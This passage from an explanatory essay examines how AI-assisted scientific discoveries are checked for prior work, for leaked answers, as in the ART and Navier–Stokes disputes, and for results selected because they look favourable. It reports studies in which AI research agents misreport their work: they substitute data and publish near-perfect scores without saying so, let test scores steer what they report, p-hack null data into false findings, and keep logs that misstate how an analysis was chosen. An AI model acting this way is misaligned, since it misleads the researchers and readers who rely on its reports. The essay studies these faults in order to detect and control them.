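Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on every measure. The AI ideas also had lower final scores, but with only 43 ideas that difference could be due to chance, so the study does not show that the human ideas were better.

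The fall in novelty scores is odd, because running an experiment cannot change what other people had already published. The human ideas kept their score, so stricter reviewing alone does not explain the fall. A worked-out method may be easier to match with earlier work than a sketch is, or disappointing results may have made the ideas seem less original. In the first study, reviewers who found an idea exciting also tended to call it novel (a correlation of 0.72). Under either explanation, a novelty rating is a poor substitute for a search of earlier work.

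AI reviewers do not solve the problem. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written reviews focus on technical validity and give less attention to novelty than expert reviews do. All three experiments used models from 2024, so their percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but rating an idea is different from searching for its source whichever model is used.

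### How to search for a precedent

These cases suggest a procedure that a claimant could follow before announcing a result, and that a sceptical outsider could repeat.

1. Write the result down in several ways. Include a more general version, the main special cases and the names that neighbouring fields would use. The solution to problem 515 was a special case of a theorem about something else. For a crystal, include the disordered version and nearby compositions.
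2. Ask at least two people to search separately, one from the field and one from a neighbouring field. Tell them, as Gupta and Pruthi did, to assume that a precedent exists.
3. Run AI searches as well, in new sessions and with more than one model. Ask for references, not for an opinion on novelty, and open every reference, because models sometimes invent them.
4. Search the older literature and other languages. Start with everything written by whoever posed the problem, since the answers to problem 333 and the harder version of problem 124 both led back to Erdős's own papers.
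5. Write to the authors of the closest earlier work. They may know of an unindexed thesis or a remark in a lecture, and they can also explain why an apparent precedent is not one.
6. Post the result with a date and wait before issuing a press release. The date protects the claim to priority in the meantime.

How long to wait for someone to find an earlier result should depend on the field. The claim of novelty for Problem 333 lasted a few hours on a website full of enthusiasts. The MatterGen paper appeared in January 2025, and the journal version of Juelsholt's critique followed in April 2026, because somebody had to reanalyse the data first. A few weeks would be reasonable for a theorem on a problem that many people follow, but a new material needs longer.

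The third step should not be used alone. Gupta and Pruthi had a model disguise the contents of published papers as new proposals, and tested whether software could detect the copying. A language model recognised the copy 89% of the time when it was given the original paper. When models had to find the original through a scholarly search engine, they succeeded in 51% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. The commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin and the academic search system OpenScholar caught none of the 36 copies they were given. The main difficulty was finding the right paper, and newer models are much better at that, as the Erdős searches showed.

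Whoever searches the literature should report the closest precedent they found and how the result differs from it, because the word "new" alone doesn't tell readers how much the result adds to earlier work. For example, a result that follows in one line from a 1982 paper is barely new.

### What a failed search is worth

One precedent is enough to refute a claim of novelty, but no number of failed searches can prove it. How much a failed search should reassure us depends on how likely a precedent was in the first place and how good the search was. Let q be the chance, before the search, that a precedent exists, and d the chance that the search would find it. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that a precedent exists is

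q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + 1 − q)

For obscure problems, q can be high. In the Gemini study of Erdős problems, eight of the 13 correct answers to the intended question already had a published solution, so suppose that q is 60%. If a search would find 70% of precedents, finding nothing still leaves a 31% chance that one exists. A second search of the same quality would reduce this to 12%, but only if it tended to miss different papers. Two people who type the same English keywords into the same database will mostly miss the same papers, so the chance will stay close to 31%. This is why the procedure includes searches across different fields, languages and formulations.

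The same failed search leaves much less doubt when the problem is famous. Specialists who have worked on it for decades have in effect been searching all that time, so q might be 2%. One failed search then lowers the chance that the result was already known to about 0.6%.

After the October 2025 episode, Bloom, Terence Tao and others began to post their failed AI searches on the Erdős website. Sawhney and Sellke call such a record a "soft certificate" that the published literature probably contains no solution. The term is apt if readers can see which model ran the search and what it was asked. Mossel's *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) describes how the certificate can mislead. A model produces a known argument without credit and, when asked, reports that it could not find the result anywhere, so the user declares it new. Mossel doesn't estimate how often this happens, but Guruswami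 and Gopalan, who had wondered about their question for years, came close to declaring a known result new.

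## Could the AI system have been given the answer?

A literature search won't show whether an AI system got the answer from an unpublished source, such as a colleague's draft, a hint in the prompt or another user's conversation. A leaked answer can still be correct, but somebody else then deserves part of the credit, and the result is weaker evidence of what the system can do alone. Often the system received only part of the answer, so evaluators also have to ask how much was left to find.

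### Six routes

| Route | What would reveal or exclude it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, in which a model first learns from an enormous body of text | A search of that text for the answer | The developer |
| Later training on selected examples and tasks | The same search, with the date and origin of everything added | The developer and its contractors |
| Live search during the run | A log of every query and every page opened | Whoever ran the system |
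| Documents supplied to the system or retrieved from a connected library | The files themselves | Whoever ran the system |
| The researcher's prompt | Every prompt, including follow-ups and abandoned attempts | Whoever ran the system |
| Users' conversations, if the developer trains on them | Account settings, and records of which conversations entered which training run | The user has the conversations and settings, and the developer has the training records |

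With a complete run log, readers can check everything the system received during the run and can almost rule out live search, supplied documents and prompts as sources of the answer. An academic who uses a commercial model can publish such a log without the developer's help, but she can't publish the training data, because she has never seen them.

Prompts need careful reading even when they do not contain the answer, because a person who knows the answer can give some of it away by naming a method, rejecting wrong attempts or asking the right question. In the experiment with Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve reached the best known size only after the researchers told it what size was possible.

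Users' conversations are the hardest route for an outsider to check, and the rules on training with them differ between accounts. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' data by default, while people with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out. The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, adds that the personal rule also applies to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Companies may remove names and other identifying details before they train on conversations, which protects users' privacy but leaves a draft proof intact.

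### Google's co-scientist and the phage tails

In February 2025 Google presented its AI co-scientist, a group of cooperating agents that propose and rank hypotheses. One prominent example came from José Penadés's laboratory at Imperial College London. His group studies cf-PICIs, which are stretches of DNA found in bacteria. They spread by exploiting phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head, which holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to the next host. Most phages can infect only a narrow range of bacteria, yet the group had found nearly identical cf-PICIs in very different species.

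After years of experiments, the group had an explanation it had not yet published. The elements make their own heads and join them to tails from many different phages, and the tail determines which species they can enter. When the researchers put the question to the co-scientist, it returned five hypotheses within two days, and the one it ranked first matched theirs. Penadés told the BBC that he had written to Google to ask whether it had access to his computer. Google said it did not.

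The system had received a large part of the answer. New Scientist reported that the material supplied to it included a 2023 paper by the group, which described how these elements steal phage tails to spread. At the time, the group believed that an element could take tails only from phages in the same cell. It later found that elements can also pick up loose tails outside the cell, which explains how they cross between species.

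Penadés acknowledged that all the pieces had already been published and credited the co-scientist with putting them together. That is a fair defence, because his own group had the same pieces but was held back by an assumption that did not constrain the system. But the last step was fairly short. Given that these elements take phage tails, that tails determine the host, and that the elements somehow reach many hosts, there are few other explanations to consider. The episode is good evidence that the system could usefully combine published findings, though it is weak evidence that the system could have found the mechanism without the 2023 paper.

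The laboratory has the prompt and the documents, so it could test this by rerunning the system without the paper, using a new prompt written by a biologist who does not know the result. Even then, the model's pretraining data might have included the paper, so the system could still have had the answer.

### Anthropic's enzyme system

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude agents had found an undescribed enzyme system in phage DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. The agents searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions, and filed 19 reports for people to review.

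One report described an enzyme gene beside a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced DNA repeats. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the system ART, and its scientists found in the laboratory that the cell makes a set of short RNAs from the repeats. They have not shown that the enzyme is active or determined what the system does.

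Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team already knew of the system. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026), which is based on New York Times reporting, says that the team had studied the system for four years without publishing its findings. It adds that the team had regularly used Claude for the last three of those years and had given it important findings about the system in the process. According to Martínez Ron's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (2026), Mestre said he had described the system in 2022. He wanted to know whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or partly through his team's work.

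Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that Claude was not trained on users' input, and that its molecular biology team had no access to users' chats. The lack of published work supports Anthropic's claim of novelty, but Mestre's complaint is about unpublished findings. If the team had no access to chats, its members could not have read his ideas there and put them in a prompt. Only the statement about training addresses his main worry. However, in August 2025 Anthropic had changed its consumer terms to let it train on personal users' chats with their permission. An outsider would therefore need to know which kind of account Mestre's team used, what settings it chose, and whether any of its chats entered this model's training data.

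The agents' notes offer some evidence that ART was found independently. According to Constantin, an agent found it on a tangent, while reading raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, and noted that the repeats were visible "by eye". Before reporting the repeats, the agent counted them, searched published work for earlier descriptions and checked whether any known system had the same layout. These steps could have produced the result without any help from Mestre. They don't rule out that earlier training made the model more likely to look beside that enzyme, because a log records what a model wrote and did, not which training examples influenced it.

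How suspicious the match is depends on how likely it would have been without leakage. Let ℓ be the chance, before anyone hears of the match, that Mestre's findings reached the model. Let a be the chance of a match if they did, and b the chance if they did not. After the match, the chance of leakage is

ℓa / (ℓa + (1 − ℓ)b)

Suppose ℓ is 5% and a is 80%. If a thorough search had a 40% chance of finding ART without leakage, the match raises the chance of leakage to about 10%. If the search had a 1% chance, the match raises the chance of leakage to 81%.

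Critics of the announcement have given a reason to think that b was fairly high. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports the biologist Lucas Harrington's view that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. If so, the find matters less, but two groups are also more likely to make it separately. There is also a selection effect, because many biologists use Claude, and whenever Anthropic announces a find, the ones whose unpublished work happens to match are the ones who will come forward.

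It is therefore quite plausible that Claude found the answer independently, though nobody outside Anthropic can confirm it. Mestre could prove that he found it first with a dated manuscript from 2022, but that would not show that Claude had learned from the manuscript.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

A dispute earlier the same month concerned a much more important result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite at some point. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof, checked in Lean, that such a flow can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on it. The official problem allows four kinds of answer, two of which permit such a force.

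Just before midnight the previous day, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had published a similar blow-up result for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Their result had also been checked in Lean. They had worked together privately for about a year with help from several AI models, and Buckmaster said they had put all their drafts into Codex.

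Buckmaster had two concerns. OpenAI had started only after it heard of his and Alpöge's progress, and had then succeeded with a smooth force, the approach the pair had quietly chosen and hardly anyone else was pursuing. He had also asked the company whether its model had been trained on the pair's Codex sessions, and said he received no answer. He stressed that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was not accusing anyone.

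OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair released it. The company added that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped to improve its models, though it considered this unlikely. A day later it went further, telling the New York Times "categorically" that nothing Buckmaster had typed into Codex during the previous two months could have affected its system, even through training (reprinted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*).

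| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Until July | Buckmaster and Alpöge make slow progress and put their drafts into Codex |
| About July 9 | Start of the two months that OpenAI's later denial covers |
| August 15 | The pair obtain blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force |
| August 22 | Lean accepts the pair's Euler proof |
| August 28 | OpenAI begins training its new internal model |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears a rumour that two Millennium problems have been solved, and launches its first agents |
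| September 5 | The agents complete the Navier–Stokes proof |
| September 6 | OpenAI finishes the Lean check and contacts the pair about a joint announcement |
| September 7 | The pair publish |
| September 8 | OpenAI publishes and says it cannot rule out an indirect influence |
| September 9 | OpenAI rules out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts of the last two months |

The dates make leakage possible but do not show that it happened. After OpenAI disclosed the August 28 date, Buckmaster wrote that the company was admitting to having "used training data from a period after we found our result", according to eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), a collection of the participants' posts. The date does not establish this, because a company can train a model in September on text it gathered in the spring. But the date does not rule out leakage through earlier training either.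 Four days is very short for training a leading model from scratch, so the new model was probably built on an older one, whose training data also matter. OpenAI also switched its agents to a further-trained version of the model during the run.

OpenAI's two statements can both be true. If conversations take more than two months to reach its training data, the company could rule out the summer's prompts and still be unsure about earlier ones. The stronger denial is valuable because it covers the period of the pair's breakthrough, but it doesn't cover the preceding months of drafts or anything Alpöge typed. Neither OpenAI nor Buckmaster has said in these statements what kind of account Buckmaster had or whether he had opted out of training, although both must be able to find out.

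The shared method has an innocent explanation. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces both results to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who developed a way to produce a blow-up by stacking infinitely many well-behaved flows. By 2023 they had published a blow-up for a version of the Euler equations, but with a force that was not smooth. Both AI-assisted teams appear to have made the method work with a smooth force. OpenAI's agents could read a cached copy of the internet, so everything except that last step was publicly available to them.

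Accounts conflict on how similar the two proofs are. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the approaches appeared to be different. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that OpenAI had solved the Euler problem by totally different means, but that its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's. After a first look, Alpöge thought the proof was closer to another Euler argument that he and Buckmaster had not published. If he is right, comparing OpenAI's proof with the pair's published papers will miss the most important similarity.

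The rumour may have been a hint. Altman confirmed that OpenAI started its attempt because of it. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, compares the rumour to news that a program has an unpatched security flaw, which can be enough for someone to set AI agents searching for the flaw. Suppose an attempt costs $5 million. If the company thinks it has a 5% chance of success, the expected cost of a success is $100 million. If a rumour raises that estimate to 50%, the expected cost falls to $10 million.

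A rumour that a solution exists reveals less than a rumour about how to find one. Elliot Glazer, a mathematician who tried to trace the story, was told that the original rumour was that Claude had proved Navier–Stokes *true*, meaning that flows always stay smooth. That would have pointed OpenAI away from the right answer. But according to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI turned to forcing after learning of the pair's work. OpenAI says it gave all four versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, and moved its resources to Navier–Stokes only after other agents had solved the Euler problem without any outside force.

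The dated prompts would settle that disagreement. If the prompts of September 1 treat the four versions equally and suggest no method, then the rumour gave OpenAI little more than a reason to try. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair every prompt, but outsiders would need to see them too. Whether the pair's private work trained the model is harder to settle. Popular AI notes that there is no evidence it did. The public literature, the rumour and 10,000 agents are enough to explain the result without it, so independent discovery is the simpler explanation. It remains unconfirmed because, as The Next Web observes, nobody outside OpenAI can verify the company's assurances.

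### What the available tests can detect

The simplest test is to check the training cutoff. If an answer was first written down in May and a model's training data end in March, the model can't have learned it in training. The test fails when the published cutoff applies only to pretraining, when the system can search the web, or when the answer circulated before publication. In both September disputes, the scientists say they typed their findings into an AI system before publishing anything, so the publication date doesn't help settle either dispute.

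A developer can also search the training data for the answer. Searching for identical wording is quick and catches copies, but it misses translations and restatements. It would have missed the 1984 solution to Erdős problem 515, for example. A developer can also use another AI model to look for passages with the same meaning, but this is more expensive and produces more false alarms. Neither method catches an answer that reaches the model indirectly, when an older model learns it from a conversation and the developer then trains a new model on text that the older one wrote.

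People without access to the training data can still test whether a model has memorised a text. They can give it the opening of a document and see whether it continues word for word, or measure whether it assigns a higher probability to the exact wording than to a paraphrase. These tests work best for passages that appeared many times in training. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) tried several such methods on models whose training data were public, so the results could be checked. In most settings the methods did barely better than guessing. A draft that appeared only once in training could easily contribute an idea without leaving a detectable trace of its wording.

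If an AI-generated proof repeats an error or invented notation from a private draft, that is better evidence of copying than a shared idea, because it is harder to explain by chance. Teachers catch copying in the same way when two pupils make the same strange mistake. Alpöge's first comments on OpenAI's proof mentioned a similar approach but no shared oddities of this kind. Scientists who worry about leakage could add one to their drafts, such as a made-up name for an intermediate result, and later ask new models what the name refers to. A correct answer would be strong evidence of leakage, but a wrong answer would be only weak evidence against it, since a model can learn an argument without retaining the name.

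Another test compares how well a model does on problems published before and after its training cutoff. In 2023 the programmer Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten older easy problems from a programming contest site, and none of ten recent ones. This suggested that the model had memorized the older solutions. (Later models routinely solve new contest problems.) Because the comparison needs many problems of equal difficulty, it can show that a benchmark score is doubtful, but it can't show where a single theorem came from.

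For a single discovery, the developer could instead give the same task to a model whose training data predate the suspected leak. Suppose OpenAI used a model trained before Buckmaster and Alpöge began their project. If that model found the proof from the same public material, Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts would have been unnecessary. A failure would prove very little, because older models are weaker. The test is even less promising for ART, because Mestre's team had used Claude for three years, and a model that predates all of the team's conversations would be far too weak to run the search. The cleaner approach is to arrange the test in advance, with problems whose answers no AI system can have seen.

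### What an outside audit could settle

In the two September disputes, most of the missing evidence is in the companies' records, which an independent auditor could examine. Mestre or Buckmaster would give the auditor the relevant conversations and account details, and the company would provide access to its training data and its records of how user data entered that data. The auditor would check whether the conversations were eligible for training, whether they or close paraphrases appear in the training data, and which employees opened them. The public would learn only the findings, so other users' chats and the company's methods would stay private.

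If an auditor found the answer in the training data, that would almost prove the system had access to it, but not show how much it helped. Finding nothing would be weaker evidence, because the auditor would depend on the company to hand over every dataset, including the output of older models, and might not recognise an idea that someone had rewritten. Some people call for training data to be made public, but no company could decently publish its users' private conversations, so an audit is the most that outsiders can expect when the answer may have come from those conversations.

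Companies delete user data under their privacy rules and replace models every few months. By the time a scientist notices a resemblance, the records that could show whether the system had been given the answer may no longer exist, unless somebody has asked the company to preserve them.

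## Do automated research systems select their own favourable results?

An AI scientist system can select its favourable results without anyone intending it to, unlike a company, where a person decides to announce ten solutions and leave out the failures. The system may run dozens of experiments and write a paper about the one with the best score, and readers may never learn about the others.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for this fault and three related ones in two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Each system takes a research task in machine learning, runs experiments and writes a paper. (The AI Scientist v2 is the successor to the system whose papers Gupta and Pruthi checked for plagiarism.)

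### A task that no model had seen

Luo and colleagues invented a task because a high score on a standard dataset might only show that a model remembered published answers. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, labelled "accept" or "reject" according to a hidden rule. A rule might require exactly three triangles, a red shape in fourth place and an even number of squares. The AI system has to build a program that learns the rule from labelled examples. Normally a researcher fits several such programs to training data, compares them on validation data, and runs the chosen one once on held-out test data.

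The first experiment tested how the systems choose benchmarks, since a researcher can make a method look good by testing it on easy datasets. Luo and colleagues offered each system 20 datasets of varying difficulty, randomly named and ordered, and asked it to pick four. They also listed the best previous score on each, which was higher for the easier ones. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. A random pick would do that about once in 4,845 runs. This is careless, but it doesn't favour the system, because the order was random. The AI Scientist v2 picked from the easiest of five tiers 47% of the time when it could see the previous scores, and 18% of the time when it could not. This is not clear evidence that it was seeking easy wins, because a high previous score is also harder to beat. Neither system favoured datasets on which its own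 method did well.

To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues randomly reversed the labels of 20% or 30% of the test examples. No program can predict a random reversal, so a program that had not seen the test labels could not score much above 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. It had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had generated itself, but had not looked at the test labels. Its papers sometimes failed to mention the replacement. Agent Laboratory also replaced the data in two of its 20 runs and disclosed this in neither paper. According to its logs, it did so to speed up training or prototyping.

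A news report about the study, reposted by Library Learning Space, described such behaviour as "making up data". The phrase is accurate for the generated datasets, but it suggests an intent to deceive that the logs do not show. The effect on a reader is much the same with or without that intent, because the paper reports 100% on a test that was not part of the assigned task.

The third experiment offered two equally valid measures of accuracy. One gave more weight to rows with many different shapes, and the other to rows with many different colours. Luo and colleagues then corrupted the test labels so that one measure came out lower, to see whether the systems would report only the higher one. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mostly on which measure the instructions listed first. When the shape measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which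 it was the lower one. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 runs and only the higher one in three, which is too few to distinguish from chance. The AI Scientist v2 replaced both measures with others in 16 of its 40 runs. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse, but a researcher who asked for a particular measure could not rely on getting it.

### When the system can see its test scores

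The fourth experiment exposed the most serious fault, which was that the internal reward function in both systems had access to the test scores. This component rates the experiments the system has run so far and selects which one to develop or report.

To find out whether this mattered, Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects. Within each project, the candidates ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the order of the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and left everything else unchanged. They presented each version to the reward function ten times. If the reward function did not use the test scores, its choices would have stayed about the same.

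| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

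The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst candidate when the scores were genuine, but chose it about half the time when that candidate was falsely given the best test score. Selecting this way uses the test data as a second validation set, so the reported score is no longer a fair estimate of how the program will do on new cases.

The experiment shows that test scores influence the choice, but not how much this inflates the results in a typical paper. In ordinary research, a program that does badly on validation data rarely comes first on the test. For a rough estimate, suppose five programs each have a true accuracy of 80% and are tested on 1,000 examples. Luck typically moves each score by about 1.3 percentage points. If it affects each program independently, the highest of the five scores will be about 1.5 points too high. With 100 programs, the highest score will be about 3 points too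 high, which is as large as many improvements reported in machine-learning papers.

### What an auditor could detect

For each of the four faults, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without, and asked a Gemini model to tell them apart. They planted some of the faults by hand because the systems had produced few or no examples of leakage and metric misuse. The model was right 51% of the time when it saw only the finished paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. For selection after the fact, the share of faulty projects it caught rose from 32% to 67%.

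This is a strong argument for access to the run log, but 74% is too low for automatic verdicts. Even with the full record, the model wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one paper in ten had a fault, only about 22% of the papers the model flagged would be faulty. A newer model would probably do better, but any auditor has very little evidence to judge from when a paper never mentions the discarded runs.

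### Asking a coding agent for a finding

Luo and colleagues tested specialised systems built on models that are now old. General coding agents, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are more common. In a survey from early 2026, 39% of economists said they regularly used one.

AI agents often refuse direct requests to cheat. Asher and colleagues gave two coding agents data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) says the agents refused to produce significant results on request and called this scientific misconduct. When the prompt instead described a search through many statistical models as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents carried it out. The estimates grew most in studies whose design left the most room for choice in the analysis.

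Refusals are also inconsistent. Kawahara and Iwase (2026), in *生成AIは研究不正をどこまで拒否するのか*, asked chatbots to remove outliers after a test had failed to reach significance. Claude always refused, ChatGPT complied 30% of the time and Gemini more than 80%. At 30% per request, a researcher who asks five times has an 83% chance of getting the result. All three complied more than 75% of the time with a less obvious form of p-hacking, which is to keep adding data until the result is significant. (Testing after each of five equal batches raises the rate of false alarms from 5% to about 14%.)

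A prompt's wording seems to matter most when there is no evidence to constrain the answer. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) warns that a researcher's stated expectation can shape an agent's work in place of the data. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested this with prompts that nudged the agents towards confirming published results. Overall accuracy did not fall. But some tasks were impossible because the data or code was missing, and the right answer was to say so. On those tasks, Claude Code's accuracy fell from 100% to 70% and Codex's from 90% to 60%.

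A much milder request can have a larger effect when the agent has data to search. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated 100 trials of an invented employment programme with 2,000 participants. The programme had no effect on any of nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, each measured twice. The researchers told the agent to explore the data as it saw fit and asked for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the next study.

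| Agent | Share of datasets with a "significant" finding |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |

A single test chosen in advance would give a favourable result 5% of the time. An agent that tested each of the 18 measurements once and reported the best result would get a favourable one about 60% of the time if the measurements were independent, and less often if they were related. Most of the agents must therefore have searched further, through subgroups or alternative statistical models. For three of the four agents, the median number of tests mentioned in their own reports was between 312 and 378.

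The same three agents corrected nearly all of their significant findings for multiple tests somewhere in the report. However, the p-value that an agent returned as its headline result was never the corrected one, and at most a quarter of the reports on significant findings gave the corrected value in the opening. Someone who read only the first paragraph would often miss a warning that appeared later in the report.

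Balani and Panda's own experiment suggests that the search does more damage than the write-up. They gave a model fixed summaries of results, which left it nothing to search, and varied the instructions. Only five of 480 answers made a result look better than it was, even though a quarter of the prompts demanded the strongest possible positive case. The opposite error was far more common. When the prompt demanded brutal criticism, the model wrongly cast doubt on a genuine effect in 29 of 30 answers. (Another AI model graded the answers.)

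Miao and colleagues found that agents with opposite beliefs about immigration reached opposite conclusions from the same data. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not with the newest models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. However, GPT-6-Luna also reported an effect in 98% of the datasets that had none. An agent can therefore be unaffected by its user's politics and still select statistically significant results.

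Good conduct on one task also does not predict good conduct on another. When given data from a famous minimum wage study, Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with the most significant of about 30 results, because this "would overstate the evidence". Hiding the origin of the data made no real difference. But the same model reported false findings in 74% of the simulated trials.

### Evidence that agents collect and then ignore

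An agent can also reach a wrong conclusion by keeping its first hypothesis whatever the experiments show. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times on laboratory tasks, many of them in chemistry, such as working out which ions a solution contains. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled the steps in a sample of the runs by type, such as hypothesis, test or evidence. The sample covered 619 tasks, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*

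In 68% of the sample, the agent obtained at least one result and then didn't use it. It stated a hypothesis that it never tested in 53%, and it revised a belief after seeing evidence against it in only 26%.

A single unused result in a long run is enough to count towards the 68%. The rate was highest (82%) in routine procedures, where an unused result may do little harm, and was 60% in tasks that required the agent to choose between hypotheses. An agent whose first hypothesis is right has no reason to revise it, so 100% would be the wrong target for belief revision. Judging how unusual the agents are would require labelling human chemists' notebooks in the same way. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

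*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (October 2026), a more direct test, suggests that the problem persists. It altered the biological data behind benchmark questions. Irrelevant changes, such as shuffling the order of genes, left 98% of answers the same, as they should. But when the researchers removed the evidence for the official answer, agents built on Claude still earned 77% of the credit. The agents noticed that the evidence was missing but often gave the same answer anyway, and reversing the evidence often didn't change it either. The Claude results cover only 22 tasks. The agents may have already known the likely answer from training, in which case a high score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that they analyse data well.

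*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, a protocol that requires the agent to give each hypothesis a probability and link every change in that probability to a specific piece of evidence. Without the protocol, the agents in the study planned and ran tests but never explicitly revised a belief. With it, they revised beliefs in both directions. The agent still chooses the probabilities, so it can weigh the evidence badly, but a reader can at least find where it did.

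### Publication bias as training data

Selection can enter before a system runs its first experiment, because its language model learns from published papers and uses search tools to find more of them. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) argues that such a system will propose too many ideas that have already failed. One example is ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs down with use. A system that relied on the early literature would find many positive studies and suggest building on them, although a large preregistered replication later found little support for the effect.

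Researchers have measured the bias in the literature itself. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used language models to examine about 100,000 political science articles from 2010 to 2024. Among those that used statistics, fewer than 2% had abstracts that reported only null findings. Chauhan expresses the distortion as a "null result gap", the share of findings that the literature presents as positive minus the share that holds up. For psychology this is 92% minus 36%, or 56 percentage points. The figure is rough, since using the 49% replication rate from the SCORE programme would give a gap of 43 points.

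How much an AI system widens this gap is conjecture. Chauhan supposes that literature search favours positive findings by a factor of 1.4, the model's summaries by a further 1.3 and automated review by a further 1.2, for a combined factor of 2.18. These numbers are loosely based on studies of related biases, such as how language models overgeneralise when they summarise papers. Chauhan calls them first-order estimates, not measurements of a working system. Multiplying the psychology gap by 2.18 gives 1.22, which Chauhan treats as an index because a gap between two proportions cannot exceed 1. Chauhan also predicts that AI-written papers will feed the bias back into later models.

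The mechanism is plausible, but it could be weak, because a model's training data may include replication failures that a specialist has missed. Researchers could measure the effect by giving the same system ordinary papers in one run and the same papers plus failed studies in another, then comparing how many of its hypotheses hold up when tested.

### Controls

For machine-learning research, the most direct control is a locked test set. The researcher keeps the test data on a machine that the AI system cannot reach. The system submits one final program, which the researcher runs once. No test scores exist before that run, so a reward function cannot favour programs that score well on the test. This control would also have exposed the 100% scores in the leakage experiment, because the same programs could not have scored much above 80% on the real test labels.

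In other fields, a reader could try to correct for the number of analyses, but it is hard to decide which ones to count. If an agent ran 312 tests, a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.00016. In the minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When Gunsilius and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any effect and ran the agent 200 times, its count ranged from 12 to 1,252. A valid correction has to include the analyses the agent would have run if the data had looked different, and no agent can list those from a single run.

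Gunsilius and colleagues instead exploit the fact that one can rerun an agent, which one can't do with a human analyst. They give it random subsamples of the data and record how often it picks the same analysis again. Let p be the reported p-value, a the share of reruns that pick the analysis on subsamples where it looks at least as favourable as in the original, and b the share on the remaining subsamples. The corrected p-value is

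pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If a and b are equal, the choice did not depend on the result, and p stays the same. In one study of immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna reported a p-value of 0.012. It picked the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 others. Correcting for this difference raises the p-value to 0.030. The agent had logged its search as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", so its log was a poor guide to how it chose the analysis.

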